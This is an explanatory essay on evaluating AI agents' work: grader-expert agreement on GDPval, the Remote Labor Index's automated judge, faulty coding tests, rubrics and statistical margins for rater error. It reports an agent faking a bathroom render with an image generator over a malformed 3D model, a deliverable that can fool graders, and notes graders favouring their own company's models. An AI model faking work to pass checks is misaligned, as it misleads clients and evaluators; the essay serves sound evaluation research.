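GDPval gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other has a preference. Replacing the tie with a coin toss would give the same credit on average, so these cases fit the algebra. When both graders call a tie, GDPval gives full credit, although two coin tosses would match only half the time. If 5% of pairs were double ties, treating ties as coin tosses would lower the agreement rates to 68.5% and 63.5%, and the accuracies to 80% for experts and 72% for the automated grader.

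Half credit also inflates the score of a grader that doesn't evaluate the work. If experts called a tie 20% of the time, software that always answered "tie" would score 60%, only six percentage points below GDPval's grader.

#### Shared errors

Errors that experts share do more damage. Suppose experts pick the right answer 82% of the time, except on the 10% of comparisons where a hidden fault misleads them and they pick the wrong answer 82% of the time. Their overall accuracy drops to 76%, but they still agree with one another 71% of the time. A perfect grader would agree with an expert 76% of the time, while a grader misled by the same faults but otherwise perfect would agree 82% of the time. An evaluator choosing between the two by agreement would therefore pick the worse one.

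A grader can also have the same preferences as the agents it grades. GDPval's grader agreed less with the experts on work by OpenAI's own capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. The 66% average includes other companies' models, so it probably overstates agreement on those OpenAI models. It also excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often could not grade or was less likely to grade reliably, in some cases because they needed internet access or a programming language other than Python.

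#### Verdicts that people give after seeing the grader's

Evaluators often save time by showing people the grader's verdict and asking them to correct it. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. If GDPval's experts had accepted 30% of the grader's verdicts without checking them and judged the rest independently, the measured agreement between grader and experts would have been 76% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.66), which is higher than the experts' agreement with each other.

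Asking people to judge before they see the grader's verdict avoids this. According to the same article, however, they then face a hard task with no structure to help them, so their labels vary and their criteria drift. Repeated verdicts can reveal the size of this problem, but if people simply copy the grader, the only visible effect is high agreement.

### The Remote Labor Index's automated judge

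The Center for AI Safety published new Remote Labor Index results in July 2026. Human evaluators accepted 15.8% of the work by Fable 5, 8.3% by Opus 4.8 and 6.3% by GPT-5.5. The previous best was 4.17%, and the best at launch was 2.5%. Better models explain only part of the rise, because the July runs also added the critic agent described earlier and allowed at least $50 per project. The budget at launch was $30, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

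Some reports put Fable 5's acceptance rate at 16.1%, including Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects, and that the rate would have been 14.6% if the remaining 22 had all failed. These figures are consistent with 35 acceptances out of 218 at that point and 38 out of 240 once scoring was complete.

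The Center also tested whether software could take over the judging. Its judge was a frontier agent that opened the professional's deliverable and the AI's in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center tuned a single threshold so that the judge's acceptance rate roughly matched the human rate for four earlier agents, then ran the judge on two models it had never seen:

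| Agents | People accepted | Judge accepted | Share of human-rejected work the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents | 3.3% | about 3% | at most 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | at least 12% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | at least 11% |

The last column is calculated from the equation behind the Rogan-Gladen correction, r = sp + f(1 − p), treating the human verdicts as the truth. Here r is the share of cases the judge accepted, p is the share people accepted, s is the share of human-accepted cases that the judge also accepted, and f is the share of human-rejected cases that the judge accepted. For the new models, the lowest possible f is calculated by assuming that the judge accepted everything people accepted.

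If a judge's wrongful acceptances and rejections cancel out when 3.3% of the work is good, a judge with the same error rates will underestimate the share of good work when it rises to 8%, because there is more good work to reject and less bad work to accept. This judge overestimated the share for the new models, so it must have become much worse at recognising bad work, accepting it more than three times as often as before. Tuning the threshold on old agents could not have prevented this.

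#### Why newer work fooled the judge

The Center attributes this to agents' weakness with professional software, which a judge must operate to inspect the work properly. Its example is the bathroom render that GPT-5.5 faked with an image generator. The client supplied a scanned plan, photos and measurements, and wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic renders. The 3D model submitted with the picture is untextured and malformed, but a judge has to open the project to see that. An agent that can't reliably use the software will see only an attractive picture. The Center doesn't report whether its judge accepted this deliverable.

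Older agents often submitted corrupted or incomplete files, which a judge can detect without much skill. A threshold's success on those failures doesn't show that it will work on files that open properly and look finished.

The critic agent may have made the problem worse. It checked each deliverable by opening files and taking screenshots, much as the judge does, so the faults that remained were disproportionately ones this kind of judge can't detect. The earlier agents probably had no critic, in which case their work would have kept more of the obvious faults.

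The judge did rank the agents well. Its rank correlation with the human results was 0.90, where 1 means the same order, and it placed both new models well above the older ones. The Center concludes that such a judge is useful for tracking relative progress but can't replace people for measuring absolute capability. Even the ranking may be unreliable when agents perform similarly. The judge's rates for the two new models differ by the equivalent of about two projects, while people accepted five more from Opus 4.8 than from GPT-5.5. A model that became better at faking renders could also rank above one that actually did the work.

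#### Could hurried people miss the same thing?

Evaluators averaged 11.4 minutes per verdict in 2025, when they could reject much of the work at the first serious flaw. Accepting a deliverable takes more care because the evaluator has to check all of it, and a convincing picture gives them less reason to look further. For example, Fable 5's engagement ring design looks far better than earlier attempts, and the crude prongs that make it unprofessional are noticeable only on closer examination.

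Human evaluators have one big advantage over the automated judge in that they don't need to master the software. Scale Labs describes a web platform that displays CAD files, code and layered design documents directly. Someone evidently noticed the faked bathroom. But a fake that deceives most evaluators is recorded as a success, so the published results can't show how often this happens. If it happens at all, GPT-5.5's true success rate is below 6.25%, and the automated judge's estimate was even less accurate than the human one.

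Evaluators could measure the problem by taking some professional deliverables, keeping the renders, replacing the 3D models with malformed ones, and counting how many the raters accept. Giving the same set to the automated judge would show whether people are better at catching the malformed models, and by how much.

Scale Labs' leaderboard lists no model newer than Fable 5, and all its grading is still manual. The 94.4% agreement rate it reports dates from the launch. Acceptance rates have since risen several-fold, so a new measurement of agreement would be more useful, especially for accepted work.

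### Are automatic tests better ground truth?

One reply to all this is that evaluators should stop relying on opinions and run the code. A test normally gives the same answer every time, and anyone can read it to see what it demands. But tests can be wrong too, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found for about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro. It describes four defects:

- Overly strict tests demand details of implementation that the instructions never mention, so they reject correct code.
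- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass.
- Misleading prompts point the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject.

Tests therefore have imperfect sensitivity and specificity, just as raters do. The results also suggest that models pass many of the broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model with the highest reported pass rate, 80.3%, passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one. Low-coverage tests probably account for some of these passes. Models may also have seen the original solutions in training, a problem OpenAI had already found in SWE-bench Verified.

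OpenAI used human reviewers to find the faulty tests, after an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. In one review, AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision on each, finding 200 broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so the total number of broken tasks could be higher.

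Tests therefore also depend on human judgment, but at an earlier stage, where mistakes are easier to find and fix. Once engineers notice that a test requires a function name that the task never specified, they can correct the test for every agent. A rater's mistake affects a single verdict and usually goes unnoticed.

The other limit of tests is that they mostly check behaviour. METR's maintainers accepted only about 40% of the agent patches that had passed the tests. For code, it seems sensible to use sound tests to reject work that fails and ask people about the rest. This is hardly possible for a logo or an animation.

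### Writing reviewers' standards into rubrics

Some evaluators ask experts to write down their standards once, so that software can apply them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. They divided their criteria into *blockers*, which a change must meet before they would merge it, and less important matters of quality. A submission that misses any blocker fails and scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on the weighted criteria it meets.

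Programs check whatever they can, such as whether the code works and whether the agent's own tests fail on the original, broken code. A language model assesses readability and style. Another model can adapt the tests to the names and wording an agent chose, so that they don't reject valid solutions over superficial differences.

Task writers also test their own rubrics by writing a bad solution that might pass and a good one that might fail, then adjusting the criteria. Unlike ordinary fixed rubrics, this process deals with some unforeseen faults before any agent is scored, though it can't find all of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version that also gives zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution.

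In one FrontierCode task, Opus 4.8 had to create a helper for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. It used the helper for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The program behaves identically, so an ordinary test would pass it, but the two parts of the warning could diverge if someone later changed the helper. The rubric treats this as a blocker, so the work scores zero. A maintainer might well ask for the change before merging, but in practice that would take one comment.

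In the June 2026 results, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Lu, Pan and colleagues say that maintainers would approve any submission that satisfies the criteria, but they give no figures on whether maintainers who read agents' submissions would merge them. That check would show whether the rubric reproduces the verdicts of the maintainers who wrote it. Lu, Pan and colleagues also describe an 81% improvement in two ways, as a lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro and as fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks. Misclassifications include wrongful failures as well as false positives, so it is unclear what fell by 81%. Cognition sells a coding agent and has an interest in the benchmark's reputation, which makes an outside check more valuable.

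#### Does splitting up the judgment help?

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, compared ways of getting language models to apply a rubric. They tested the methods on student essays, biology answers, logs of agents ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests, all of which experts had graded. The simplest method gave the model the whole rubric in one prompt. More elaborate methods rewrote the rubric, split it into weighted sub-criteria, or optimised the prompt automatically.

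The simple method generally did best. With GPT-4.1, splitting the rubric into sub-criteria increased the average gap between the model's grade and the expert's from 10% to 24% of the scale for harmful requests and left it almost unchanged, at about 13%, for essays.

This is only weak evidence against FrontierCode's approach. In the RAND study, a language model wrote the sub-criteria and an algorithm set their weights using artificial examples, whereas maintainers wrote FrontierCode's criteria. The RAND study's graders were also older models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. But the result fits Mazeika and colleagues' experience that meeting separate criteria doesn't guarantee acceptable work.

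Dev and colleagues treated the expert grades as the truth but warned that human graders make mistakes. They suspect that wrong grades may already prevent some of these benchmarks from showing further improvement. The same limit held a perfect grader to 82% on GDPval. Once a grader is more accurate than the expert grades it is scored against, more and more of its apparent errors are actually the experts' mistakes.

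#### Planting errors to test a rubric

Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by inserting errors themselves. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) copied a language model's medical answers and inserted one clinically relevant error into each copy. A grader then scored both versions with the same rubric. The scores were often identical, and in one example the altered version recommended a hundred times the safe dose.

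The rubrics worked best when they included a criterion for the specific fact that was wrong. In a separate test with 490 pairs of correct and incorrect answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from the most detailed rubrics. The share of tied scores on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. This weakness is hard to remove because no rubric can list every fact that an answer might get wrong.

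The researchers knew which version contained the error, so they needed people only to judge whether the error mattered. Twelve clinical reviewers judged 117 pairs, with two reviewers for each, and in 80.3% of reviews they said that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs, which is almost exactly what chance would produce, since two reviewers who said yes to 80.3% at random would have agreed on 68.4%. Most of the errors probably mattered, but the reviews don't reliably show which ones.

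### Testing whether a grader can replace a rater

A grader doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, and the practical question is often whether it does at least as well as the person it would replace. Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed a test of this in 2025, the alternative annotator test. It needs at least three people who have judged the same sample of work:

1. Set one rater aside.
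2. For each deliverable, check whether the grader or that rater better matches the remaining raters. If they match equally well, both get credit.
3. Repeat this with each rater set aside in turn.

The grader passes if, for at least half of the raters, its result is significantly better than the rater's result minus a fixed allowance. The allowance reflects the money and time the grader saves, so it is larger when the raters are expensive experts.

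This is fairer than just comparing 66% with 71%, because it sets a standard in advance and accounts for chance. But the remaining raters' judgments are still treated as the right answers, so a grader that misses the same things they do has an advantage over one that doesn't.

The test can also pass a useless grader when nearly all the work fails. As estimated earlier, the average evaluator accepted between 2.5% and 4.6% of the deliverables in the first Remote Labor Index results. A program that rejected everything would have agreed with an evaluator at least 95% of the time, more often than a second evaluator did, and would probably have passed. Running the test on a sample with similar numbers of accepted and rejected deliverables can prevent this.

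### Correcting many automatic verdicts with a few human ones

Evaluators can also keep a flawed grader and estimate how far out it is. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2023, called *prediction-powered inference*. The grader judges everything, people judge a random sample, and the difference between them on the sample corrects the grader's overall rate:

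corrected rate = grader's rate on all the work + (people's rate on the sample − grader's rate on the sample)

Take an invented grader that is about as lenient as the Center for AI Safety's judge. It accepts 400 of 2,000 deliverables, or 20%. People and the grader both judge a further 200 from the same agent, chosen at random:

| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 14 | 22 |
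| Grader rejects | 2 | 162 |

People accept 16 of the 200 (8%) and the grader accepts 36 (18%). Correcting the grader's 20% rate by this difference gives 20% + (8% − 18%) = 10%.

The correction removes the grader's bias but adds noise from the sample. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points for the 200 human verdicts alone. The evaluator would have done better to ignore the grader, because it disagrees with people too often to be useful with this correction.

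A later refinement weights the grader by how well it predicts the human verdicts. The estimate becomes the human rate on the sample plus a fraction of the difference between the grader's two rates. In the example, the best fraction is about 0.34, which gives 8% + 0.34 × (20% − 18%) = 8.7%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. Matching that precision without the grader would take about 270 human verdicts, so using the grader saves about 70 human verdicts.

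A more accurate grader would reduce the need for human verdicts far more. If it had wrongly accepted only three of the 200 deliverables and wrongly rejected one, even the simple correction would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. Matching that precision with human verdicts alone would take more than 500 of them.

An automated judge needs to be checked against human verdicts on a sample of each new agent's work. The Center for AI Safety tuned its judge on work from four earlier agents, but that work did not show how lenient the judge would be with GPT-5.5. Human verdicts on 60 randomly chosen GPT-5.5 projects would probably have exposed the problem, because the judge would have accepted about seven more of them than people did.

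The method corrects the grader's results towards the verdicts the raters would have given on all the work. If they would have accepted a faked render, it counts as a success in the corrected rate. Evaluators could therefore use some of the time the method saves to have experts examine the sampled deliverables more slowly, with every file open.

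## How wide the error on an acceptance rate is

In the example at the end of the last section, 200 human verdicts gave an acceptance rate with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. That figure includes only the error from sampling deliverables. If one severe rater had given all 200 verdicts, another rater might have accepted many more of the deliverables, and the standard error would not reflect that difference. Including raters as a source of error can easily make the margin of error 50% wider.

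### An error budget

Classical test theory combines all measurement error into a single term. In 1963 Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced *generalizability theory*, which divides the error by source so that researchers can see which source contributes most. In an example from Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2025), people write essays on several prompts, and several raters mark the essays. The variance of the marks (the square of their standard deviation) is the sum of seven parts: one each for people, prompts and raters, one for each pair of these, and one for all three together.

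An evaluation of a single agent has a similar budget:

| Source of variation | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The benchmark happens to contain many easy jobs | More tasks |
| Raters | One rater is more severe than most | More raters |
| Rater-task pairings | A rater who dislikes minimalism gets the minimalist logo | More tasks, or more raters per task |
| Occasions | The whole panel is in a lenient phase | Judging on widely spaced dates |
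| Agent runs | The agent would have succeeded on a second try | More runs, or more tasks |

Adding tasks reduces the error in three of the five rows, but not the error from severity or a lenient month. Most statistical advice on AI evaluation covers the first and last rows. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool, derives standard errors on that basis, and extends them to repeated runs of the model. Its formulas have no term for raters, which is reasonable for mathematics or coding questions that software can score but a serious omission if evaluators apply them to acceptance judgments.

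### Why one rater's verdicts are not independent

Suppose evaluators divide *n* deliverables from one agent at random among *R* raters, so that each rater judges *n*/*R* of them and each deliverable gets one verdict. If rater *j* could judge an unlimited amount of this agent's work, they would accept a share p_j of it. Across all the raters the evaluators could have hired, these shares have mean *p* and variance σ².

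The rate that rater *j* records can differ from *p* for two reasons. The rater may be unusually severe or generous, which contributes a variance of σ². The rater also sees only *n*/*R* deliverables, which contributes about p(1 − p) divided by *n*/*R*. Averaging over *R* independent raters divides both contributions by *R*:

variance of the acceptance rate ≈ p(1 − p)/n + σ²/R

The first term is the usual formula for independent verdicts. The second depends on the number of raters but not on the number of tasks. (Strictly, the second term should be multiplied by 1 − R/n, because the first already includes a little of the variation in severity. The correction is tiny when each rater judges many deliverables.)

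METR illustrates its adjustment for the human baseline with a raw acceptance rate of 34%, and its study had 95 tasks and four maintainers. If the verdicts were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.34 × 0.66 / 95) = 4.9 points

which gives a 95% interval of about 9.5 points either side. Now assume that maintainers' severity has a standard deviation of 10 points, so that about two-thirds of them would accept between 24% and 44% of this agent's work. The standard error becomes

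√(0.34 × 0.66 / 95 + 0.10² / 4) = 7.0 points

and the interval widens to about 13.7 points either side. Instead of 24% to 44%, it runs from 20% to 48%.

Under this assumption, the correlation between two verdicts by the same rater on different deliverables is only 0.01 / 0.2244, or 0.045, so the effect is easy to miss. But each rater judges about 24 deliverables, which gives hundreds of slightly correlated pairs per rater, and together these double the variance. The 95 verdicts therefore provide about as much information as 47 independent ones.

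With ten times as many tasks, the usual formula would understate the error by even more. For 950 tasks and the same four raters, it gives a standard error of 1.5 points, but the real one would be 5.2. However many tasks these four raters judge, the real standard error can't fall below 5.0, which is 10 points divided by the square root of four.

#### Is 10 points a reasonable assumption?

No two maintainers in METR's data reviewed the same patch, so the data can't be used to measure how much maintainers differ in generosity. The best comparison in the evidence covered so far is probably the 2014 NeurIPS scores, from which Cortes and Lawrence estimated how generous each reviewer was. If those reviewers had each accepted every paper above the same fixed score, and 34% of papers had cleared it on average, their acceptance rates would have had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.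 Maintainers of one project may share conventions that reviewers at a large conference don't, so their standard deviation could be below 10 points.

METR's scoring also limited how much a maintainer's strictness could change an agent's acceptance rate, because it automatically counted patches that failed the tests as rejections. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 63 of the 95 tasks, so a maintainer would have to accept 15 percentage points more or less of the patches they read to move its overall rate by 10 points.

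Four raters are too few to estimate how much acceptance rates vary among raters in general. If evaluators observed a standard deviation of 10 points among four people's true acceptance rates, the 95% interval for the standard deviation in the wider population would run from about 6 to 37 points, assuming the rates follow a bell curve. With so few raters, evaluators have to take their estimate of this variation from elsewhere or show how the result changes under several values.

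### Resampling patches and resampling people

METR calculated its intervals with a *bootstrap*. A computer draws patches at random from the study, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. It calculates that sample's acceptance rate, repeats the process many times, and uses the spread of the rates as the margin of error.

Every resample contains verdicts from the same four maintainers in roughly the same proportions. The spread therefore shows how the rate might vary with other patches, but not with other maintainers. For a rate of 34% on 95 tasks, this method gives an error of about 4.9 points, as the usual formula does, not 7.0.

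Whether that is an error depends on what METR wants to conclude. The narrower interval is right for how these four people would judge more patches of the same kind. Arguably, the sole Sphinx maintainer in the study even represents Sphinx's actual standard, since a small project may have only a few people who can merge code. But METR draws conclusions about maintainers in general, so the uncertainty should include the choice of people. The main finding holds either way. Combining a severity error of 5 points with the 2.2-point standard error of METR's unadjusted 34.9-point gap still leaves the gap more than six standard errors from zero.

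An obvious fix is to resample raters as well. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this makes. In one of their datasets, the same 123 people each rated all 350 chatbot conversations for safety. They simulated two models, one matching the human ratings and one with some of its responses randomly altered, and checked whether a statistical test could distinguish them.

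With 5,000 ratings, a comparison of the models' accuracy gave a p-value of 0.019 when raters were sampled separately for each conversation, and 0.045 when the same sampled raters judged every conversation. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good, so sampling raters separately made the evidence look stronger than it was. In another dataset, each group of raters had judged a batch of 20 online comments. The comparison of accuracy needed 500 ratings to reach significance when the analysis ignored the batches, and 2,500 when it kept them together.

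The penalty may be smaller for code, where raters' opinions probably vary less. Resampling also works poorly with very few raters. With four raters, there are only 35 different resampled panels, and the method underestimates the severity part of the variance by a quarter on average. Miller's *clustered* standard errors, which account for related questions such as several about one passage, have the same weakness if evaluators treat each rater as a cluster. Clustering can still matter, since on one reading test the clustered error was three times the ordinary one.

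### Six successes against five

The first Remote Labor Index results put Manus ahead with an automation rate of 2.5%, followed by Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5 with 2.1%. With 240 projects, those rates mean six successes against five. (Mazeika and colleagues also mention a private set of 230 projects for quantitative evaluation, but no whole number of successes out of 230 rounds to 2.5%.)

The main problem here is the small number of successes. The usual formula assumes that the possible results form a symmetrical bell curve, which they don't when the rate is close to zero. It gives Manus an interval of 0.5% to 4.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two successes, it gives −0.3% to 2.0%, which includes impossible negative rates. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that such intervals usually understate the uncertainty by a wide margin on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred data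 points.

A *Wilson interval* is a better choice. It contains every true rate that the observed result would not clearly contradict, using the standard error implied by each rate. The interval is about 1.2% to 5.3% for six successes out of 240 and about 0.9% to 4.8% for five, so the two overlap almost completely. If one evaluator had rejected instead of accepted a Manus project that passed by two votes to one, the agents would have tied.

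Weighting projects by their dollar value makes the figures even less stable. Mazeika and colleagues also report how much each agent would have earned from the projects it completed. Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 completed the same number, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858. Manus earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. The most expensive project cost over $10,000, so completing it would have increased Manus's total almost sevenfold.

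Even the Wilson interval doesn't account for differences between raters, though this matters less at such low rates. If a severe rater accepts 24% of an agent's work when others accept 34%, the same proportional change in odds would lower a rate of 2.5% by only about one point.

### What cancels when raters judge two agents

A severe rater lowers both agents' scores, so much of the effect disappears from the difference between them. Suppose two agents attempt the same 95 tasks, and for each task one of four raters judges both deliverables. The raters accept 32 deliverables from the first agent and 20 from the second:

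| | Second agent accepted | Second agent rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First agent accepted | 14 | 18 |
| First agent rejected | 6 | 57 |

The difference is 12 deliverables, or 12.6 points. Only the 24 tasks on which the agents' results differ contribute to its standard error, which is about √24 / 95 = 5.2 points. The 95% interval extends about 10 points either side of the difference, so the first agent is clearly ahead.

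If separate panels of four had judged the agents on separate sets of 95 tasks, the difference in severity between the panels would alone have produced a standard error of 7.1 points, and the total would have been 9.5. The interval would have been plus or minus 19 points, far too wide to show which agent was better. Miller recommends comparing models question by question because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. With human raters, using the same panel for both agents also cancels out the raters' severity.

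The first agent's rate of 34% is no more certain than before. Evaluators can be fairly confident that one agent is better than another without knowing whether people would accept a quarter of its work or nearly half. Dividing an agent's rate by a human baseline from the same raters partly corrects for how severe they are, but adds the baseline's sampling error.

Cancellation also fails if raters favour different agents. One maintainer may particularly dislike a model's verbose code, while another may not mind it. This is a rater-agent interaction, in the terms of generalizability theory, and adding more tasks does not remove it from the difference between agents. Anand (2026) measured it in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, using 350,000 scores that language models gave to chatbot answers. Anand defines reliability as the share of the variance in systems' average scores that comes from real differences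 between them. For MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, reliability with a single judge could reach at most 0.60 even with unlimited questions, or 0.80 when Anand counted only current judges.

The limit rose to 0.99 when the judges picked the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, but the answer that came first then gained almost nine percentage points. Human raters may have stronger or weaker preferences than these models, and nobody seems to have measured this for acceptance judgments. The same algebra applies to human raters, so adding a second rater to a comparison that rests on one would help more than adding another hundred tasks.

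#### Adjusting for severity

When raters judge different work, a statistical model can estimate how severe each one is. The *Rasch model*, from educational testing, has a simple form for a yes-or-no verdict:

log-odds of acceptance = quality of the deliverable − severity of the rater

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied an extended version to 15 raters' scores for news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. Before the adjustment, a model called T5 had the best average score of any AI system. Afterwards, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

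Severity alone probably doesn't explain so large a change. Most of the raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a generally harsh rater should have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model to each system separately, after they were unable to estimate a version with all the systems together, and separate fits may not share a common scale. They present the work as a proof of concept.

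They do, however, correctly require raters to overlap, either by judging the same deliverables or through a chain of deliverables shared with other raters. Without any overlap, a low acceptance rate could mean either a severe rater or bad work, as with pytest and Sphinx, for which METR had only one maintainer each.

### What majority voting fixes

Another response to unreliable verdicts is to collect three and go with the majority. Take raters with a sensitivity of 0.68, which is METR's human baseline, and a specificity of 0.90, which is an assumption. A majority accepts good work if all three raters accept it or exactly two do:

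0.68³ + 3 × 0.68² × 0.32 = 0.76

The same calculation for bad work gives a specificity of 0.97, up from 0.90. If 30% of an agent's work is acceptable, the share of wrong verdicts falls from 17% to 9%.

Majority voting makes the acceptance rate less accurate. One rater would accept 27% of this agent's work and the majority would accept 25%, which is further from the true 30%. Voting removes most of the wrongful acceptances but only about a quarter of the wrongful rejections, so the two kinds of error cancel out less. Voting is therefore more useful for deciding which deliverables are good than for estimating how many are. To estimate the true share, an evaluator still has to correct for the panel's sensitivity and specificity, as with a single rater.

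Majority voting can reduce accuracy. If each rater independently accepts only 40% of some kind of good work, perhaps because it looks unconventional, a majority of three raters will accept about 35% of it.

These figures assume that raters make their mistakes independently. If instead a tenth of the bad deliverables are convincing fakes, like the bathroom render, and every rater accepts those and rejects the rest, each rater's specificity is still 0.90. The majority's specificity is then also 0.90, no matter how many raters vote. In a milder case, 8% of the bad work fools each rater nine times in ten, and each rater wrongly accepts 3% of the rest. Voting then cuts wrongful acceptances from 10% to only 8%, whereas it would cut them to 3% if the errors were independent.

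Collecting three votes per task also does not make up for a small panel. If the same four people cast all the votes, the acceptance rate still depends on how strict those four are.

### Estimating rater error without an answer key

Majority voting gives a careful rater and a careless one equal weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each rater's error rates from the verdicts alone, and then weights the raters accordingly:

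1. Take the majority verdict on each deliverable as a provisional answer.
2. Use these answers to estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity, and the share of work that is acceptable.
3. Use those estimates to calculate the probability that each deliverable is acceptable.
4. Return to step 2 with the probabilities in place of the provisional answers, and repeat until the numbers settle.

Suppose the method has settled on these values, with 30% of the work acceptable:

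| Rater | Sensitivity | Specificity | Verdict on one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 0.95 | Accept |
| Ben | 0.70 | 0.90 | Reject |
| Carl | 0.60 | 0.70 | Reject |

The odds that the report is acceptable start at 0.30/0.70. Ana accepts 90% of good work and 5% of bad work, so her acceptance multiplies the odds by 18. Ben's rejection multiplies them by 0.30/0.90 and Carl's by 0.40/0.70. This gives odds of 1.47, or a 60% probability that the report is acceptable, although a majority vote would reject it.

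Raters' error rates can be estimated from the pattern of agreement among them, without knowing the correct answers. Three raters can produce eight combinations of verdicts on a deliverable, which gives seven independent frequencies to estimate seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the share of acceptable work. Two raters would give only three frequencies for five unknowns, so the method generally needs at least three raters. With exactly three, estimating the unknowns uses all seven frequencies, leaving none to test the method's assumptions.

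Those assumptions are hard to meet. Each deliverable must have a correct verdict, which rules out work on which competent raters can disagree without either being wrong. Raters must be right more often than chance, because otherwise swapping "acceptable" and "unacceptable" could fit the ratings equally well. Each rater's error rates must be the same for easy and hard work and must not change over time. Among deliverables with the same correct verdict, one rater's mistake must not make another's more likely.

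If the last assumption fails, the method can underestimate the best rater's accuracy. Suppose 30 of 100 deliverables are good, 10 are convincing fakes and 60 are plainly bad. Two raters look only at the pictures and accept the 30 good ones and the 10 fakes. The third opens every file and accepts exactly the 30 good ones. Because independent raters would be very unlikely to make the same ten mistakes, the method estimates that the first two raters are perfect and that 40% of the work is acceptable. It therefore gives the third rater a sensitivity of 75%.

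The method also needs enough successes. When only six of an agent's 240 deliverables pass, an estimate of anyone's sensitivity is based on just a few cases. Adding human work of confirmed quality and deliverables with planted faults would help with both problems, because the evaluators would already know which of these should pass.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an evaluator with 95 verdicts from four raters can afford to improve the study. The table keeps the 34% acceptance rate and the 10-point spread in severity, and assumes that two raters agree with a kappa of 0.35, about the level at NeurIPS and GDPval. Where a task has three raters, it uses the average of their votes, not the majority:

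| Tasks | Raters per task | Raters in total | Verdicts | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 4 | 95 | ±13.7 points |
| 95 | 3 | 4 | 285 | ±12.1 points |
| 285 | 1 | 4 | 285 | ±11.2 points |
| 95 | 1 | 12 | 95 | ±11.1 points |
| 95 | 3 | 12 | 285 | ±9.1 points |
| 285 | 1 | 12 | 285 | ±7.9 points |

Dividing the original 95 verdicts among 12 people narrows the error slightly more than getting three times as many verdicts from the same four people. Recruiting and training eight more maintainers costs money, and METR had to find its four by cold email. But where qualified people are available, hiring more of them for less time each is probably the cheapest improvement.

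For the same number of verdicts, new tasks are better than extra raters per task, since a second verdict on the same deliverable adds no information about other tasks. That changes when tasks are expensive. If a new task costs *c* times as much as a verdict, and the size of the panel is fixed, the most efficient number of raters per task is about

√(c × (1 − κ) / κ)

where κ is kappa. In the July 2026 Remote Labor Index runs, each project had a budget of at least $50. If evaluators earned $50 an hour, an average verdict of 11.4 minutes would cost $9.50, which makes *c* about 5. With a kappa of 0.35 the formula gives three raters per task, the number that Mazeika and colleagues used. For a benchmark where running the agent costs almost nothing, it gives one.

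*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) explains that the best way to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters depends on the measure. More items are generally better for checking whether a model matches the majority verdict, while more raters are better for capturing the range of opinion. Both researchers also worked on *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology that simulated comparisons between models for various divisions, using data on toxic comments, chatbot safety and similar questions. The smallest budgets that gave reliable results almost always had more than ten raters per item. The researchers found that about 1,000 ratings could be enough if evaluators chose the right balance.

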